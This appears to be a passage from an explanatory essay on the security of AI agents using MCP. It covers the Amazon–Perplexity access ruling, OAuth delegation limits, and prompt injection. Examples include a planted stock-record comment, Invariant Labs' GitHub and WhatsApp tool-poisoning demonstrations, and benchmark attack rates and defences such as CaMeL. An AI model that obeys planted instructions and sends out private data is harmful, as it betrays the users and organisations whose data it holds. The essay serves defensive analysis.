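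The main question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers, Perplexity or the user. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't act by itself, and that Perplexity's servers direct everything the assistant does. Amazon relied on an earlier case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Judge Smith noted that the earlier case had assumed access without discussing it. The law punishes "whoever" gains entry to a computer, meaning a person or a company, and the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user gains entry, with the assistant's help. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers accomplices to a federal crime.

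The ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction and the facts then before the court. It leaves open whether, on different evidence, Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough to count as gaining entry itself. A court might well treat an agent differently if it ran in the cloud and connected to Amazon from there. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and Amazon can still restrict agents through the terms its customers accept.

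On 10 September the appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). By 21 September Amazon had gone back to court, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something Perplexity had told the appeals judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon was presumably trying to build the different record that the ruling had left room for. It had also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its store. The August ruling does not prevent that, because it gave agents no right of entry and decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws.

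### What a credential leaves out

Amazon could identify the customer in every one of these requests, but it couldn't tell from that whether a person or a program was shopping. OAuth provides more information because a token is tied to a client as well as a user. But the token shows the supplier only that Dana once approved a certain client for certain permissions, and that the caller holds the token. Anyone who steals the token can use it until it expires. The supplier can't tell which model generated the call, whether Dana asked for it, or whether the model was following instructions hidden in a web page. MCP requests include a client name and version, such as `retail-agent` 1.0, but the client supplies these itself.

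Permissions are also much coarser than the instructions people give. Dana might tell her agent to order up to 312 units of item 4471 before Friday if the price is below £4. The token can carry the scope `orders:write`, but her limits exist only in the agent's instructions, so the supplier cannot enforce them. OAuth has an extension for such detailed permissions, but MCP's authorisation rules do not build on it. The supplier could define narrower scopes or cap orders itself, but the supplier would choose the cap, not Dana.

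A similar problem arises when an agent keeps its access for a long time. Authorisation servers can issue refresh tokens, which a client exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. An agent that checks stock overnight needs one, but the supplier then can't tell whether the agent is doing what Dana wants or still carrying out a task she forgot to cancel in March.

The problem gets harder with more companies. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical MCP deployment involves more than a user and one application. Suppose the retailer's agent uses A2A to hand an order to a freight company's agent, which calls the supplier's MCP server, which in turn needs data from a separate warehouse firm. MCP forbids the supplier's server to pass on the token it received, because a token that works in several places is dangerous if it leaks. The server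 has to get its own token for the warehouse firm. Each company can then check its immediate caller, but the warehouse firm may see only the supplier, and the core rules don't require the request to name Dana or the retailer. Such onward connections are common. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 connected to a further service on the user's behalf. Companies could record the whole chain if they agreed to use another OAuth standard, for exchanging tokens, which has a field that names who is acting for whom.

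The supplier can ask for a person's approval before it accepts a large order, but the retailer's software sends the answer, and the supplier can't verify that Dana saw the question. It can instead send her to a page on its own website, outside the retailer's software, where she has to log in and confirm. That is stronger evidence that she approved the order, unless she is using a browser like Comet, whose assistant can press the button for her.

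If the agent orders 3,120 units when Dana wanted 312, neither MCP nor A2A determines who pays. Judge Smith wrote that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for agents like Perplexity's. The retailer and the supplier can settle this in their contract, for example by making the retailer liable for every order placed with a token that its staff obtained. The supplier would then care less about which program placed the order, and the retailer would have a strong reason to control which agents its buyers use. Such a contract works for 200 known customers but doesn't cover an agent whose operator has never dealt with the supplier.

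## What can go wrong once an outside tool is connected?

By the time Dana's agent calls `getStockLevel`, two firewalls have let the connection through, the supplier's certificate has shown whose server it is, and the token has shown that Dana approved the client. These checks control who may connect, but they don't affect what the language model does with the text of the reply.

### A comment in the stock record

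Suppose the supplier's stock records have a comments field where hauliers can leave notes about deliveries. One morning, somebody using a haulier's login writes in that field that buyers must email their last three months of orders to a certain address to keep their allocation. Later that day, Dana asks her agent how many units of item 4471 are in Leeds, and the server returns the comment along with the answer, 312. Dana's agent can read the retailer's orders and send email, so the model may send the orders to that address before it answers her.

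This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction and follows it. Everything else worked correctly. The supplier was honest and passed on a comment that nobody there had read.

In 1999 the retailer's ordering program would have displayed the comment or ignored it. A programmer had decided in advance what the program did with each field of a reply, so the words in a field could not add a step. The Blaster worm did turn data into instructions, but it relied on a bug, which Microsoft patched, whereas a model that acts on written instructions is doing what its makers trained it to do.

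The programmer Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* why the makers can't just switch this off. Everything a model reads goes into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and models can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Dana could tell hers to ignore any instructions it finds in replies. That lowers the odds that it will follow them, but an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways.

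### Several parties in one context

A web browser has a similar problem, since it runs code from many sites that have no reason to trust each other. Its same-origin policy works because the browser tracks which site each script came from and blocks a forbidden request whatever the script contains.

An AI application can also tell which server sent what, but it puts Dana's request, the tool descriptions from a dozen servers and all their replies into one context, the text the model reads before producing its next output. The application can label each part with its source, but the labels are more text, and whether the model treats each part according to its label depends on its training. Padilla traces several kinds of MCP vulnerability to this arrangement, in which a model reads descriptions and stored data as trusted context and then writes the arguments for real operations.

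The application could run a separate model for each server, which would be close to what browsers do. But Dana would then lose much of the reason for having an agent, which is to compare the supplier's stock with the retailer's sales and act on the result. Websites also needed to share data, so browser makers added a way for a site to name the others that may read from it. Dana would need a rule for which text may influence which action, and that is much harder to write than a rule for who may read what.

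Using several servers together seems to make attacks easier. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from MCPBench, a set of 847 scenarios that its developers ran on three models from 2024. Attacks that spread from one server to another succeeded 19.7% of the time when the agent used ordinary tool integrations and 61.3% of the time with MCP. The success rate for planted text in general rose less, from 31.2% to 47.8%. Newer models resist far better, so the gap between the two setups is more informative than the rates themselves.

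### Private projects in a public repository

Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed in May 2025 how this could happen with tools that the user had good reason to trust. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private, and its official MCP server gave an agent the user's access to both. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository.

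For Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers set up a demonstration account, filed an issue that contained instructions, and asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues. The agent read the account's private repositories and published what it found in a proposed change to the public one, including the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

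The researchers found no flaw in the server's code, so GitHub could not fix the problem alone. They proposed a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that developers can avoid the attack by checking each action before approving it. Claude's desktop application asked for approval by default, but the researchers suspected that many users chose "always allow".

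In August 2025, GitHub began scanning for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). This blocks a likely and damaging kind of leak, but a scanner that looks for credentials would presumably miss other private data, such as a salary.

### A tool description that changed after approval

A model decides when to call a tool partly from the server's description of it, which the user approves once, if asked at all. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) describes an agent connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server that the researchers controlled. The second server offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced its description with instructions for handling WhatsApp messages. The agent then sent the user's message history to the researchers' number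 through WhatsApp.

The model never had to call the second server's tool, so isolating that server's code would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption made no difference, because the agent reads messages after decryption. The application asked the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation box showed only the harmless beginning of the message.

Invariant Labs had already warned of this kind of change, which it calls a "rug pull". It has no close parallel in the 1990s, when a changed CORBA interface usually broke the retailer's program. A model adapts to a new tool description at once. This saves 200 retailers from rewriting their programs, but it also lets the supplier, or anyone who breaks into its server, change part of the instructions the retailers' agents follow.

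A client could store the tool's approved description and ask for approval again whenever it changes. But honest suppliers also reword their descriptions, so a retailer with 40 suppliers would get a steady stream of requests, nearly all of which it should approve.

The researchers also got the agent to leak the user's contacts without a malicious server, by sending the user an ordinary WhatsApp message containing instructions. They had to adapt the wording to its surroundings, and suspected that models give tool replies less authority than tool descriptions.

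Both cases are demonstrations, so they don't show how often such thefts succeed. Larger tests suggest that the method isn't limited to one application. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) cites MCPTox, a benchmark that tested malicious tool descriptions on 20 agents, using tools from 45 real servers, and recorded success rates of up to 72.8%.

### The NSA's guidance

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which gives advice to organisations that use MCP. It compares MCP with early web protocols, which were similarly flexible and underspecified, giving developers freedom but leaving safe use unclear. It also quotes the MCP project's statement in its own documentation that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

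The NSA lists both of Invariant Labs' cases. It attributes the GitHub leak to blanket access, which let "malicious or compromised tools" copy private material into public places. This explanation is too narrow, because the tools in the demonstration were sound and the instructions came from a stranger's bug report. The agency is clearer on approvals, noting that a server the user already trusts can often gain new abilities without anyone being asked to approve them.

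The NSA's main advice is to put agents, tools, models and users in separate trust zones, and not to let a privileged model accept whatever a public-facing tool returns. It recommends keeping tools for public data separate from tools for sensitive data, and preferably running servers that handle private data locally. It also recommends an outgoing proxy that allows connections only to named addresses, and logs that record each call's parameters and the identities involved.

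At the retailer, this would mean that the agent that reads suppliers' comments can't open the order history. The outgoing proxy, a remedy from the 1990s, would stop an agent from posting orders to an unknown website. It would not have stopped either of Invariant Labs' attacks, because the data left through GitHub and WhatsApp, which the user had allowed.

The guidance came out two months before MCP's July revision, so a few of its complaints, such as those about session IDs, concern parts the maintainers have since removed. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moved enforcement from the protocol to developers and their servers, where tools that watch the network can't see it. For example, visible identifiers replaced sessions, and an attacker can plant text telling the model to reveal a `basket_id`.

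The NSA (2026) warned in a press release that these are not isolated problems that developers can patch at the interface. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about MCP in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, writing that "capability exposure is easy to standardize, but trust is not". They add that A2A lets agents hide their plans and tools from each other, which suits companies but makes it harder to verify what an agent did or decide who is liable.

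### Defences and what they cost

Willison names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Removing any one prevents the theft. Dana's agent has all three, and it would be safe from the haulier's comment if it could not send email or read old orders.

Narrow permissions are the most dependable defence, because the supplier's or the retailer's ordinary software enforces them whatever the model outputs. They also prevent some useful work. An agent confined to one repository can't move a fix from one project to another, and one that can't send email can't warn the Leeds store that stock is low. Permissions also can't stop an agent from misusing an ability it needs, so one that is allowed to place orders can still place a wrong one.

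Human approval works if the person reads each request in full. An agent that asks about everything saves Dana little time, and she will probably stop reading after the first few dozen requests. An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask. Approval is more useful when the application asks only about actions that send data out or can't be undone, and shows the whole message.

Gateways can do more than check the tool's name. They can compare a description with the approved copy, look for credentials in outgoing calls, and use a detector to search for planted instructions, much as web application firewalls search requests for signs of attack. But legitimate tool descriptions also contain instructions, such as when to call the tool. The detector tested in *Log-To-Leak* (2026) flagged 74 of 90 pieces of text from GitHub's MCP server as injections, and 136 of 159 across five well-known servers.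 An administrator who blocked everything it flagged would lose most of the tools. The NSA considers MCP-aware proxies immature and advises caution in using them with sensitive data.

Some developers add a warning to the model's instructions, which takes almost no effort. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a warning lowered an attacker's chance of success within ten attempts from 99.8% to just 99.5%. The model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about leading models.

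**Separating untrusted text from decisions** comes closest to the browser's approach. In CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2025, one model sees only Dana's request and writes a short program that calls `getStockLevel` for item 4471 and reports the number. A second model, which can't call any tools, extracts the number from the reply. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each call. The haulier's comment might cause the second model to extract a wrong number, but it can't make the program send an email.

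The drawback is that the plan is fixed before the agent has read anything, so if Dana asks her agent to do whatever a supplier's message requests, the first model can't write the program. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares CaMeL with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete planted instructions before the agent reads the text. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of the user's tasks the agent still completed under attack.

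| Defence | GPT-4o mini: attacks | GPT-4o mini: tasks | Llama 3.3 70B: attacks | Llama 3.3 70B: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 70% | 25% | 35% |
| PromptArmor | 12.5% | 75% | 5% | 35% |
| CaMeL | 5% | 32.5% | 2.5% | 25% |

On GPT-4o mini, CaMeL let through two attacks and PromptArmor five, but each figure comes from 40 runs, so that difference could be chance. CaMeL's effect on completed tasks is clearer, since it cut them from 28 to 13. On these numbers PromptArmor looks like the better choice, but it relies on a model's judgement, and attackers can write text to fool that model too. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of planted text that tampers with the user's own task, includes attacks rewritten to get past a detecting model.

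### Attack rates before and after

The companies that make the leading models have also trained them to resist, and added safeguards around them. The results have improved quickly:

| Model | Test | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | web browsing | 13.8% | 1.9% | added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | web browsing | 8.0% | 1.4% | added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | added safeguards |
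| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | newer model |

The first two rows are from Anthropic, whose automated attacker had 100 attempts at each scenario and adjusted its approach as it went. VentureBeat reported the third, from February 2026. All 200 attempts against the same model failed in a restricted coding environment, so a rate for a model means little without the setting. The Decoder reported the last row, from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, and noted that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

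The number of attempts matters as much as the model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate for one strong attack in an earlier Gray Swan test. At that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, so the attempts weren't independent. Some scenarios probably failed early, while others resisted repeated attempts.

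In August 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive through web pages, emails or tool replies. The haulier's comment is an indirect attack, and so is nearly any attack that could come from another organisation's server.

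These percentages don't measure the chance of a breach in ordinary use, since most text contains no attack and the testers were trying hard. But a malicious comment in the supplier's stock record reaches every retailer who asks about item 4471. If 2% of 200 agents followed it, the attacker would have four companies' orders, whereas a closed firewall port would block all 200 connections.

### Did the web not start out just as insecure?

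Defenders of MCP can reply that the web was also unsafe at first, but companies used it anyway and fixed it as they went. The NSA's comparison with early web protocols partly supports them. The last two years also partly support them, since MCP gained login rules and attack rates on leading models fell severalfold.

The way the web fixed similar problems is less encouraging. Invariant Labs compares its WhatsApp message to early SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Filters for suspicious text helped, but attackers found new spellings. Sites ended the problem when they began sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text could never run as a command. Browsers also keep sites separate whatever a page contains. For prompt injection, the industry has mostly built better filters and better-trained models. OpenAI conceded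 in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. A month later, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days, all through the same flaw.

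For agents to follow the web's path, designs like CaMeL would have to become practical enough for ordinary use. Losing half the completed tasks is too much for most companies, though a stronger model might lose fewer. The supplier would have to mark which parts of a reply came from outsiders, because the retailer can't know that hauliers write in the comments field. As with browsers, only a few companies would need to build the separation into their applications for it to reach most users, and that is already close to being the case.

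Improvement through use also depends on people finding out what went wrong. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep few logs or none. Padilla compares MCP servers to the early days of npm, the public library of JavaScript packages, with many single-author projects, little security review and no standard way to report flaws. A retailer whose agent emailed its orders to a stranger may never learn of it, and then nobody would fix the flaw.

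The web also never became perfectly secure. People still bought things on it because card issuers covered most fraud and shops could reverse a bad sale. Orders placed by agents could work the same way, since the supplier can cancel 3,120 units if Dana notices in time. But a customer's prices can't be made secret again once a competitor has read them, so companies may reasonably let purchasing agents read outside text long before they let agents that hold secrets do so.
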